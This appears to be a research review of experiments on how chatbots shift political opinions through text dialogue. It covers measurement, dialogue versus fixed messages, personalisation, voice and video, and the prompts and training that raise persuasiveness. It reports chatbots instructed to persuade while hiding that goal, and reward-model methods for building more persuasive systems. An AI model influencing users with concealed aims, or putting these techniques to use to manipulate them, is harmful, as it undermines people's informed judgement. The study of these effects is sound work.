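# Persuasion and influence through text-only dialogue with language models

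## What a text conversation with a language model is and how its influence is measured

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude lets a person exchange messages with a language model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and that some of their conversations are about politics. These conversations can change what people think. Researchers study how much and how they do so mainly with one type of experiment, whose results are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how a chatbot works and what the experiment measures.

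### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot's operator, the organisation that runs it, writes instructions called the system prompt, which the software places before every conversation. Users do not normally see these instructions, which can set a tone, rule out subjects or give the model a goal. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to support a policy using facts and evidence, without revealing that goal. Afterwards, 98 to 99 percent knew they had talked to a chatbot, but the study disclosed its purpose in writing to only one group, about a third of the sample.

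When the user sends a message, the software joins the operator's instructions, all earlier messages from both sides, and the new message into one long text. The model uses that text to calculate a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 300 words takseveral hundred such rounds. Many current models write working notes in the same way before they reply, and the user may never see these notes.

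What a person writes early in a conversation, such as a worry or a half-formed reason, is still part of the input when the model writes its tenth reply. The model can therefore tailor an argument to the person without a stored profile of them, and a mistake the person made earlier can also affect its answer. Nothing carries over between conversations unless the software stores notes and adds them to the next one, as some products do.

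A language model that has had only its first, general training converses poorly. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers correct this with post-training, a later stage that shapes how the model converses and what its replies are meant to achieve. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did a simple version of this, training openly available models on 100,000 example conversations so that they could hold an open-ended chat. Commercial developers also adjust their models towards replies that people rate highly. People tend to like fluent, courteous replies that take their side, so this training makes models fluent and agreeable.

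The user sees only words on a screen, without a face or a voice. The language model also lacks the standing of a doctor or an old friend.

People found text conversations with computers engaging long before programs could write well. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, presented ELIZA, a program that compared the user's sentence with stored patterns and rephrased it as a reply. For example, it could answer "I am unhappy at work" with "How long have you been unhappy at work?" Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, a role in which answering remarks with questions seems natural. Many early users reportedly believed the program understood them, even after its limits were explained, and the habit of reading human traits into simple programs is still called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum later argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) against leaving important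 decisions to computers. The ELIZA stories are anecdotes about engagement, and they don't show whether the program, which had no facts or arguments to offer, changed anyone's opinion.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is the broadest term and covers any change in what someone believes or does that another party causes, intentionally or not. Persuasion, in the narrower sense, gives people reasons they can inspect. They can also reject those reasons, as Simon (2026) points out in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Manipulation deceives or bypasses people's judgement. For example, a bank clerk who lays out the interest rates on two accounts is persuading the customer, while one who invents a deadline to rush the customer is manipulating them.

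*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, draws these distinctions differently. It uses "persuasion" for all influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, and treats manipulation as the harmful part. It reserves "rational persuasion" for influence with transparent goals, relevant facts and room to deliberate. It defines deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. The scheme excludes coercion (forcibly restricting a person's options) and nudging (changing how the options are presented).

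According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and how to separate it from legitimate influence. Emotional appeals are one difficult case. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives emotional framing as an example of influence that can work through cues other than the merits of an argument, and it often does work that way. But a true account of a child's illness is both emotional and a relevant reason to donate to a hospital.

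Accounts also differ on whether manipulation has to cause harm. Akbulut and colleagues say the process itself wrongs the target, even when the attempt fails, because it works against the person's ability to reason. As they describe it, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

Experiments in which a chatbot hides its purpose are hard to label. A chatbot that offers checkable facts while under orders to conceal its aim gives people reasons they can inspect, but it does not meet the requirement that its goals be transparent. Most researchers still call this persuasion. The ratings they collect cannot show whether that label is right, because people can change their opinions for good or bad reasons. Akbulut and colleagues named their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

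### The before-and-after experiment

The persuader is the party that tries to change a view, and the persuadee is the person whose view the researchers record. A turn is one message from the persuadee and the reply to it. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom followed a now-common sequence. Each passed a short writing test and read in a consent form that the study might involve talking to an AI. Each then received one random political issue and rated three statements about it from 0 to 100; the average was their opinion score. The researchers randomly assigned participants to either a persuasive conversation of two to ten turns or a control group without one. Everyone then rated the same statements again.

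The persuasive effect is a difference between two averages:

persuasive effect = mean final rating in the persuasion group − mean final rating in the control group

In an invented example, the statement is "The city should close its centre to private cars", and 400 people take part, 200 in each group.

| | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion group | 48 | 60 | +12 |
| Control group | 48 | 51 | +3 |

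The effect is 60 − 51 = 9 points. The persuasion group moved by 12 points, but 3 of those would probably have come anyway. A control group's ratings can change because people answer offhand the first time and think a little harder the second, or because a first rating that was extreme by chance moves back towards the middle.

Random assignment makes the groups alike only on average, so researchers usually adjust for people's starting ratings. Suppose the persuasion group had started at 47 and the control group at 49, and the persuasion group had still finished 9 points higher. Suppose also that, within each group, someone who starts one point higher tends to finish 0.8 points higher. Without any persuasion, we would then expect the persuasion group to finish 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points lower than the control group, so the corrected effect is 9 + 1.6 = 10.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues used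 a statistical model of this sort in their 2026 experiments. Their model also adjusted for the issue, the number of conversations a persuadee had already had, and differences between individual persuaders and persuadees.

In some designs, the chatbot's side depends on the person's starting opinion. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had the model support a statement if the person's first rating was 50 or below and oppose it otherwise. They multiplied the change in rating by +1 when the model supported the statement and by −1 when it opposed it, so someone who moved from 70 to 58 under opposing arguments scored +12. A control group matters even more in these designs because the chatbot always argues against the side a person started on, so an extreme first answer that drifts back by itself looks the same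 as persuasion.

### Reading the numbers

A percentage point is one point on the 0 to 100 scale, or one person in a hundred where the outcome is a yes or no. It differs from a percentage. If one chatbot has an effect of 8 points and another has an effect of 10, the second is 2 percentage points, or 25 percent, more persuasive, and a headline could use either figure.

Studies that use different scales can be compared by expressing their effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports attitude change as the final rating minus the first, divided by the standard deviation of the first ratings. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, a difference of 6.8 points between two groups came to 0.25 standard deviations, which implies a standard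 deviation of about 27 points. The invented 9-point effect would be about a third of a standard deviation on such a scale.

Another sample of people would have given a slightly different average. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. With 200 people per group, the 9-point effect might have an interval from 6 to 12. Ten times as many people would narrow it to roughly 8 to 10. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. The interval accounts only for chance, so a badly chosen sample or a leading question can still shift the whole range away from the true value.

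Researchers can also fool themselves by trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. To guard against this, they can preregister a study by filing a dated plan, before collecting data, that states the outcomes they will measure and the analysis they will use. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their 2026 studies, but not the follow-up survey they added months later.

An average effect can hide large differences between people. An effect of 9 points might mean that everyone moved by 9, or that half the group moved by 18 and the rest didn't move. Moore and colleagues asked for a rating after every message from the model and sorted people into two clusters by how their ratings changed. In the first, 44 people barely moved, while in the second, 40 people shifted considerably early on and then moved partway back. The sample is small, and asking repeatedly may change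 the answers, but a single rating at the end would not have shown this pattern.

A one-point shift also doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. When *Nature* reviewed *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a 2025 experiment on election candidates by Lin and colleagues, one referee remarked that a supporter who drops from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint.

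### What the control group does

In an empty control group, people just answer the questions twice. The persuasion group also spends ten minutes with a chatbot, and the novelty or effort of doing so might affect its answers. People in an active control group therefore chat with a model too, but about something harmless. Moore and colleagues used topics such as whether dogs are better than cats, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* used fluoride, recycling, antibiotics and artificial sweeteners. Subtracting the active control group's result from the persuasion group's result separates the effect of the persuasive content from the effect of chatting.

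Studies measure a chatbot's influence against different control groups, so their results should not be ranked together. The control group of Akbulut and colleagues read information cards that favoured one side, so their figures measure the chatbot's effect beyond that of a one-sided leaflet. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr use "control" for people who talked to the same persuasive chatbot without a warning label. Ratings in that group rose by 12.6 points, but the study had no unpersuaded group, so it is unclear how much of that rise would have happened anyway. Their comparisons between labels are still sound, because everyone talked to the same chatbot.

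Dropout can bias a comparison that began fairly. If people annoyed by the chatbot quit before the second rating, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants dropped out after assignment, at somewhat different rates across conditions. The researchers re-ran the analysis assuming that none of the dropouts had changed their views, and the main results held.

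### Objections to the design

Participants in these experiments were paid volunteers. Another referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* objected that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than distracted or cynical voters. An expert commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* makes a similar point about payment and consent forms. Researchers respond by setting quotas for age, sex and party and checking whether a result holds across subgroups. These steps help with the mix of people, but the samples still leave out those who would have closed the chat, and a paid session still differs from daily use.

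A second worry is that participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and respond accordingly, which methodologists call an experimenter demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018) ran the fullest test of this in political science, reported in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*. They repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random subset what the study was meant to show. On average, this did not change the results. When the researchers also offered money for answers that fitted the hypothesis, differences sometimes appeared, though not in the pooled data.

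*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) likewise provoked the bias on purpose, to set bounds on how large it could be. Across 11 classic tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 27 points, that would be 3 or 4 points, or about a third of the roughly ten-point effects that large chatbot experiments tend to find. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

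This evidence applies only partly to chatbot studies. Mummolo and Peterson expected weak demand effects partly because respondents in a typical survey experiment see a single version of the material, which makes the hypothesis hard to guess. Someone who rates a statement, reads ten minutes of arguments for it and then rates it again can quite easily guess that the study is testing whether the arguments persuade.

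Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result is more direct. Participants who read the chatbot's instructions knew which way it was meant to push them, and they moved 6.3 points, about half as far as the others. If a wish to please had driven the ratings, stating the aim should have raised them. However, the notice may have looked like a warning, and a participant who wanted to be helpful might have responded by resisting. I give the first reading more weight, but the experiment cannot rule out the second.

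Most second ratings come within minutes of the conversation, when the arguments are fresh. Follow-up surveys test whether the effect lasts. They also address part of the worry that participants are trying to please the researcher, since politeness should not last for months. In *Nature*, Lin and colleagues reported a follow-up after one month, when a third of the effect remained. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* cites this result as an answer to critics who expected the effect to vanish. The longest follow-up so far is by Hackenburg and colleagues, who surveyed their participants again after five to ten months. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. Some real effect had therefore lasted, but so small a remainder cannot show how much of the original 12.9 points was conviction and how much was courtesy.

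## What dialogue adds to a fixed message, and what text lacks beside speech and video

The persuasive effect is the difference between having a conversation and receiving no persuasion at all, so part of it might come from any decent argument on the subject, including one on a leaflet. To find out what dialogue contributes, researchers compare it with a fixed message, a persuasive text that people read once, with no replies. They can also have the same model speak aloud or appear as a face on a screen, to see what people gain or lose with text alone. Few researchers have done this with opinions as the outcome, and most of the evidence on speech and video is indirect.

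### What a reply can do that a page cannot

Suppose a shopkeeper opposes closing the city centre to private cars because her suppliers deliver by van. A leaflet writer doesn't know this and will probably cover air quality and road safety, which matter to more readers. The shopkeeper may agree with every line and still oppose the plan. In a conversation, she can type her objection, and the model can reply that the plan still allows delivery vans.

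The model can also choose its next argument based on her last answer. If she seems unmoved by air quality, it can move on to customers who come on foot. A leaflet writer has to choose and order the arguments beforehand, and may fill much of the space with points that a given reader already accepts or doesn't care about.

A chatbot can also ask people for their reasons. Someone who has to explain her view may notice how little supports it, or she may think of good reasons and become more certain, so it isn't obvious that asking helps the persuader. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight persuasion strategies. One was deep canvassing, a doorstep campaigning method in which the canvasser asks about people's own experiences and listens without judging. It did worse than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Language models may be bad at deep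 canvassing, but the result gives little support to the idea that chatbots persuade by getting people to talk about their views and experiences.

Conversation also holds attention. Participants in the same experiments could leave after two turns and keep their fixed fee, but they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average, while most people read a 200-word message in about a minute.

### Conversation against a 200-word message

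Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversation with a fixed message by having some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. GPT-4o wrote the messages in one experiment and GPT-4.5 in another. Conversation was more persuasive with both models (p < 0.001).

| Model | Gain from conversation | Gain in percent | Implied effect of the message | Implied effect of the conversation |
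|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.94 points | 41 | 7.2 points | 10.1 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.60 points | 52 | 6.9 points | 10.5 points |

The last two columns are calculated from the reported gains. If 2.94 points is 41 percent of the message's effect, that effect is 2.94 / 0.41 = 7.2 points. The message's effect was therefore about 70 percent of the conversation's with GPT-4o and about two-thirds with GPT-4.5.

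A model makes more arguments in a nine-minute conversation than fit into a 200-word message. The extra three points of persuasion could come from answering the individual, holding their attention, or supplying more material. Researchers could separate these by giving people the full transcript of someone else's conversation on the same issue. Readers would get as much material, but none of it would be written in response to their own objections. If their views changed as much as those of the people who chatted, the back-and-forth itself would be adding nothing.

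*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) uses a design closer to this. Participants thought through a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, all instructed not to recommend anything. A comparison group read one fixed response per dilemma, which a language model had assembled from overlapping content. Their screen looked the same, including the label "Thinking partner", but had no box to type in. The main finding is that interacting with the models temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns. Because the chatbots didn't argue for a position, the study tests whether chatting changes people's values and doesn't measure how much dialogue adds to an argument.

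### A Hebrew-language study that found no difference

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) found no advantage for conversation over written paragraphs. The study asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Half the participants had a GPT-4 bot as a partner and half had another person. In each half, 50 people discussed the questions with their partner on the messaging app Telegram, and 50 read a paragraph by their partner on each question. Then everyone answered the questions again.

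People who talked with the bot changed 19.2 percent of their answers, and people who read its paragraphs changed 18.4 percent. With human partners, the figures were 23.6 and 21.2 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Bayesian tests favoured the conclusion that format made no difference.

The study was too small to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, though. Each group gave 250 answers. If these were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 0.8-point difference between the two bot groups would run from about −6 to +8 points. A 41 percent advantage over the paragraphs would be 7.5 points, which is inside that range. The real interval is wider, because each person gave five answers and those are not independent.

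The outcome measure was also coarser, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't register smaller shifts in opinion, such as a move from 20 to 35 on a 100-point scale. Havin and Kleinman had no group that answered twice without a conversation in between, so some of the changed answers may come from people who were already undecided. They also gave each bot random opinions, so it often agreed with the participant from the start.

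The pattern of changes is more informative than the totals, which were similar. People who talked with the bot tended to change their answers where it disagreed with them and keep them where it agreed. People who read the bot's paragraphs did not reliably keep their answers where it agreed. The conversations could therefore have been more persuasive and the readers' changes more random, but 50 people per group are too few to establish this. Participants also had to cover five topics in one chat, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model a single issue.

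*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports no significant difference between formats. It compares eight results from one-off messages with four from interactive exchanges, and the effect for one-off messages was 0.048 lower (confidence interval −0.200 to 0.101). These effects measure how persuasive models are relative to humans, so the comparison would not detect a benefit of conversation that was equal for both. The large direct test by Hackenburg and colleagues deserves more weight, and it found that conversation gained about three points over a short message.

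### Where in a conversation opinions move

A longer conversation helps a persuader only if opinions keep moving. In the turn-by-turn ratings that Moore and colleagues collected, people who barely moved ended with a mean change of 0.039, while those who shifted early and then drifted partway back ended with 0.437. If these figures are fractions of the full scale, they equal about 4 and 44 points on a 100-point scale.

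All 84 people in this analysis discussed the same statement, "Social media are making people stupid", with GPT-5 over four turns. The researchers limited each of the model's messages to 300 characters, or about 50 words, so its messages together were about as long as the fixed message in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Much of the shift in people's views came early in the conversation.

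This suggests that the first replies cause most of the change, but the early jump has other possible explanations. At the start, 54 of the 84 people rated their agreement at 65 or higher, so the model argued against the statement and their ratings had a lot of room to fall. People who started higher were also more likely to end up in the group that moved a lot. Some may just have corrected an offhand first rating, and only nine people had a control conversation, which is too few to tell. Moore and colleagues caution that their two groups differ mainly in how far people moved overall, and that distinguishing finer patterns in timing will take larger samples.

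The partial drift back is harder to explain by a careless first answer. People may have had second thoughts after typing a few replies.

### A second agent in the conversation

Dialogue can also give the person being persuaded a companion. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 Japanese crowdworkers take part in text chats about eating regular or balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second AI agent called Yuu took the same role as the participant and received the same arguments. Yuu expressed doubt for two turns, then from the third turn either accepted the advice or continued to express doubt. Some participants first had five turns of small talk with Yuu.

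The researchers compared people's answers about their eating habits before and after. Working from the differences they report, the groups with Yuu compare as follows with the group that talked to the persuader alone:

| Group | Attitude change relative to no second agent (five-point scale) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Yuu agrees, after small talk | +0.27 | no |
| Yuu agrees, no small talk | −0.16 | no |
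| Yuu never agrees, after small talk | −0.36 | yes |

A companion that kept doubting made the persuader less effective. The persuader did better with a companion that came to agree than with one that kept doubting, but any benefit over having no companion was too small to distinguish from chance. Without small talk, the estimated effect relative to no companion was slightly negative.

Participants also rated how far they had accepted the advice at each turn, and in both groups where Yuu agreed, these ratings jumped at turn three. The timing fits conformity, the tendency to go along with others. But in the first two turns, while Yuu was still sceptical, acceptance had been notably lower than among people who talked to the persuader alone. Part of the jump was therefore a recovery from this lower level, which Yuu's doubts had probably caused. Participants gave the ratings after the conversation,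 while looking back over the transcript, and had practised beforehand by judging whether an agent had accepted a piece of advice, so they could easily have guessed what the experiment was about.

The attitude measure also used different questions before and after the chat. The researchers first asked how often people ate three meals a day, and afterwards asked how often they would like to. Most people would like to eat better than they do, so the change within a group is weak evidence of persuasion. The comparison between groups is still fair because everyone answered the same two questions.

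### What personal data add

Personalisation gives a model information about the person in advance, so it can fit its arguments to them from the first message rather than only as they type. This worries people because companies and political campaigns hold a lot of such data.

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people in the United States debate a proposition online with either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received a few facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

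GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. This gives odds of 0.644 / 0.356 = 1.81, the source of the widely quoted figure of 81 percent higher odds (confidence interval 26 to 161 percent). Without personal data, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant.

Hackenburg and colleagues found much less. They tried three ways of personalising:

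- They added the person's first rating, and the reasons the person had written down for it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age and party.
- They trained a second model to use all of this to predict which of several candidate replies would persuade that person most.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No personalisation method added more than one point in any of the experiments. The gain is real but small compared with an effect of around ten points, and it is a fraction of the roughly three points that came from having a conversation.

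Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. The 81 percent figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to human debaters, so it combines the effect of the data with any advantage GPT-4 had without it. The 0.43 points is the difference between models with and without the data. The equivalent figure from the debates would be the difference between GPT-4 with and without the data, which is smaller than 81 percent. Two effects don't necessarily differ just because only one is statistically significant.

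An effect also sounds larger when it is reported as a change in odds than as a change in points. Suppose 30 percent of people would agree more with their opponent after debating a human. Raising the odds by 81 percent would increase that share to about 44 percent, and many of the additional people might have moved only one step on a five-point scale.

The format of the conversation probably matters too. Salvi and colleagues used a formal debate with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, which gave the opponent few chances to find out what the participant cared about. In an open chat of seven turns, people tell the model a lot about themselves. The shopkeeper mentions her delivery vans in her first or second message, and a file with her age and party adds little to that. On this reading, the 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to a conversation. They don't show that fitting arguments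 to a person is useless, because the models without personal data could do that too. A profile may help more with a fixed message, which can't be adjusted to the reader's replies.

Chance may explain some of the rest. Salvi and colleagues divided 900 people among several conditions, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues studied tens of thousands. Small studies with striking results tend to overstate the effect.

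### Text beside speech and avatars

Text lets people set their own pace and reread earlier messages. The lack of a visible speaker may weaken claims to authority most. Moore and colleagues had a language model score persuasive messages for logic, emotion and authority, counting lines such as "an ER doctor told me" as authority. The more the persuader relied on authority, the less people changed their views. This held among 32 of their own participants (p = 0.048) and in 750 debates from the experiment by Salvi and colleagues (p = 0.031). This is only a correlation, and persuaders might turn to authority when their argument is already failing.

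The same team had 24 people talk with the model aloud. Opinions moved more in this group, and among the 32 people who typed, than among the nine people in the control conversations. But the researchers compared each group only with the control group and did not test speech against text. A comparison between groups of this size would reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is over twice the whole effect of a typical persuasive chat. People in the audio group could also read a live transcript as they listened.

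*Is Voice Really Persuasive?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) compared speech with text in virtual assistants that recommended products. Participants found the text assistant more human-like, although the researchers had expected speech to have the advantage. That impression was associated with a better opinion of the brand and more willingness to buy. Listening also took more mental effort than reading. The assistants were much simpler than current models, and their voices less natural, so the result might not hold today.

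In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 play a version of each participant 30 years older, in a conversation of roughly seven to ten minutes. One group typed, another heard a clone of their own voice, and a third saw an animated portrait of their aged face that spoke with the cloned voice. A control group talked with a neutral voice that had no personal story. Each group had 23 people.

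The main outcome was future self-continuity, the sense of being connected to the person one will become. Compared with the control group, it rose by 0.60 points in the text group, 0.76 in the voice group and 0.74 in the avatar group, with standard errors of 0.20 to 0.24. These increases differ by less than one standard error, so chance could easily explain the differences. The avatar most increased how vividly participants could picture their future self, by 1.08 points compared with 0.86 for text, but that difference was not significant either. Participants did not rate any format as more persuasive than another.

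Albrecht and colleagues conclude that the quality of the conversation matters more than its format. Their samples were too small to detect a moderate advantage for voice or video, so they don't fully support that conclusion. The text group also saw a picture of their own aged face beside the chat, so the condition was not text-only. The study measured how close participants felt to their future selves, which is a different outcome from changing their minds about a policy.

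Format did seem to affect what people talked about. Career and business advice made up 52.6 percent of messages in the text group. Reflections on life and the future made up 18.7 percent of messages with text, 26.0 percent with voice and 31.1 percent with the avatar. If this holds up, a persuader who needs people to open up might do better with speech than text, even where the same argument works equally well in both.

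Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a much longer trial, in which nearly a thousand people used a chatbot by text or voice for four weeks. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. According to Albrecht and colleagues' summary, voice had some benefits over text at first, but these faded with prolonged use. The trial did not measure persuasion, but it suggests that a difference between voice and text in a single session might not last.

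The largest recent persuasion experiment with speech has no text group. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the United Kingdom to rate on an 11-point scale whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their own views. In some conversations the researchers assigned the model a position, but they did not tell it to persuade anyone. Opinions moved towards the assigned position, and moved further when the model argued that feminism has not gone far enough. Opinions also shifted towards "not far enough" when the model had no assigned position.

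Spoken conversation can therefore change opinions, but the experiment can't show whether it does so better than text. Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing the two as sparse. A fair comparison would also require choosing what to hold equal. Their conversations averaged about 1,300 words, and people who type for ten minutes may well exchange a different number. If so, giving both groups the same amount of time would expose one to more argument than the other.

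### Text beside video

Video is easier to compare with text, because a transcript can keep the words the same. In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) used 72 political clips and gave more than 7,000 Americans either a video, a detailed transcript or nothing. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video than if they read the transcript. The format had much less effect on their attitudes. Giving people video instead of a transcript made no more difference than giving them a transcript instead of nothing, and possibly less.

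Plain text thus loses more as proof that something happened than as a way of making an argument. Chatbots mostly offer arguments, so being limited to text hurts their persuasiveness less than it would in a conversation about whether a politician really said something.

These clips and transcripts were all fixed messages. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a text chatbot with a video of a human speaker. The issue was whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that US state colleges charge residents. Some of the 5,198 participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which followed guidance from research on doorstep canvassing. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who could not afford college because of their status. The researchers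 chose this video because it had worked well in an earlier study. A placebo group watched something unrelated.

The outcome was the average of three policy questions on five-point scales. Relative to the placebo group, support rose by 0.363 points after the chat and 0.349 after the video. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196, a little over half their initial size. The differences between chat and video could be due to chance, and the samples are large enough to make a big advantage for either format unlikely. The reported p-value of 0.601 implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to +0.07 points for the immediate difference.

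The video in this experiment had a face, a voice and a true personal story, while the chatbot could answer objections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one feature. Dialogue and video might each have helped by a similar amount, or neither might have mattered much. Distinguishing these possibilities would require also testing a transcript of the teacher's story and a chatbot that speaks.

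A three-minute video is also longer than most political ads. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, Chen and colleagues used real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ads were more persuasive than the chats by 0.059 points on the five-point scale (p = 0.018), but the two were nearly equal when the measure was simply whether people supported the policy. The ads lasted a minute at most, while the median chat had five messages from the model and four from the participant.

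## Facts and claims as the main driver of opinion change

A 200-word message is roughly two-thirds as persuasive as a conversation, so much of a chatbot's persuasive effect must come from what it says and not from the exchange itself. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training and its instructions to find out what makes some conversations more persuasive than others, and concluded that the number of factual claims matters most. Their evidence is extensive but mostly correlational, and a later test on newer models only partly supports their conclusion.

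The researchers ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 language models and 707 political issues. Some people took part more than once, so the total of 76,977 participants represents 42,357 different people. The researchers chose ten of the issues from polls by the firm YouGov, partly because public support for them was moderate. They assembled the rest from YouGov's list of topics and from policy positions that GPT-4o wrote, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. They included only policy issues and left out topics about individual people, such as politicians.

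### Larger models

The researchers measured a model's scale by the amount of computation used in its initial, general training. The smallest model, Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), moved opinions by 1.24 points, which was not clearly different from zero. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters moved them by 8.70 points in the same experiment.

Across 17 models without any persuasion training, the effect rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computation:

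gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(how many times more computation)

Ten times the computation predicts a gain of 1.59 points (confidence interval 1.07 to 2.13), and a hundred times predicts about 3.2. The estimate for a tenfold increase was 1.83 points among the open models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way, and 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85) among models that companies had trained by their own undisclosed methods. Scale may still help the companies' models, but differences in how they were trained make any benefit hard to detect.

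Two versions of GPT-4o show how large those differences can be. The August 2024 version had an effect of 8.62 points, and the March 2025 version 11.76. Averaged over all the conditions in that experiment, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, which is more than the formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to post-training because they treat the two versions as equal in scale. The true scale of both is unknown, so they relied on an outside estimate.

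### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. The more successful one used a reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This increased the persuasive effect of two open models by 2.32 points, from a starting level of 7.3.

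The smaller of the two, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rose 51 percent, from 5.93 to 8.97 points. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and they warn that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. However, the small model relied on a much larger reward model, a version of GPT-4o, to choose among its replies at every turn. Training that reward model took tens of thousands of conversations with real people.

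Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average from the same procedure. The researchers suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which would limit the gain from choosing the best one. If the persuasiveness of 12 candidate replies follows a bell curve, the best is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so halving the standard deviation halves the average gain from a perfect reward model.

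The other method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate examples. The researchers used 9,270 conversations in which people had been highly persuadable or the model highly persuasive, and the gain was 0.26 points (p = 0.230), which chance could explain. The choice of examples may be part of the reason, because a large change of opinion can come from a good argument or from someone who was easy to convince, and a model that imitates both learns little about which arguments work.

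### Eight sets of instructions

The researchers randomly assigned the eight persuasion prompts in every experiment. Seven described strategies from research on political persuasion, and the basic prompt described none. The table compares each of the seven with the basic prompt, across all experiments and in the final one alone, where the models made the most claims.

| Prompt | Instruction to the model | Points relative to basic, all experiments | Points relative to basic, final experiment | Claims per conversation, final experiment |
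|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use rhetoric found in UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
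| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's core moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

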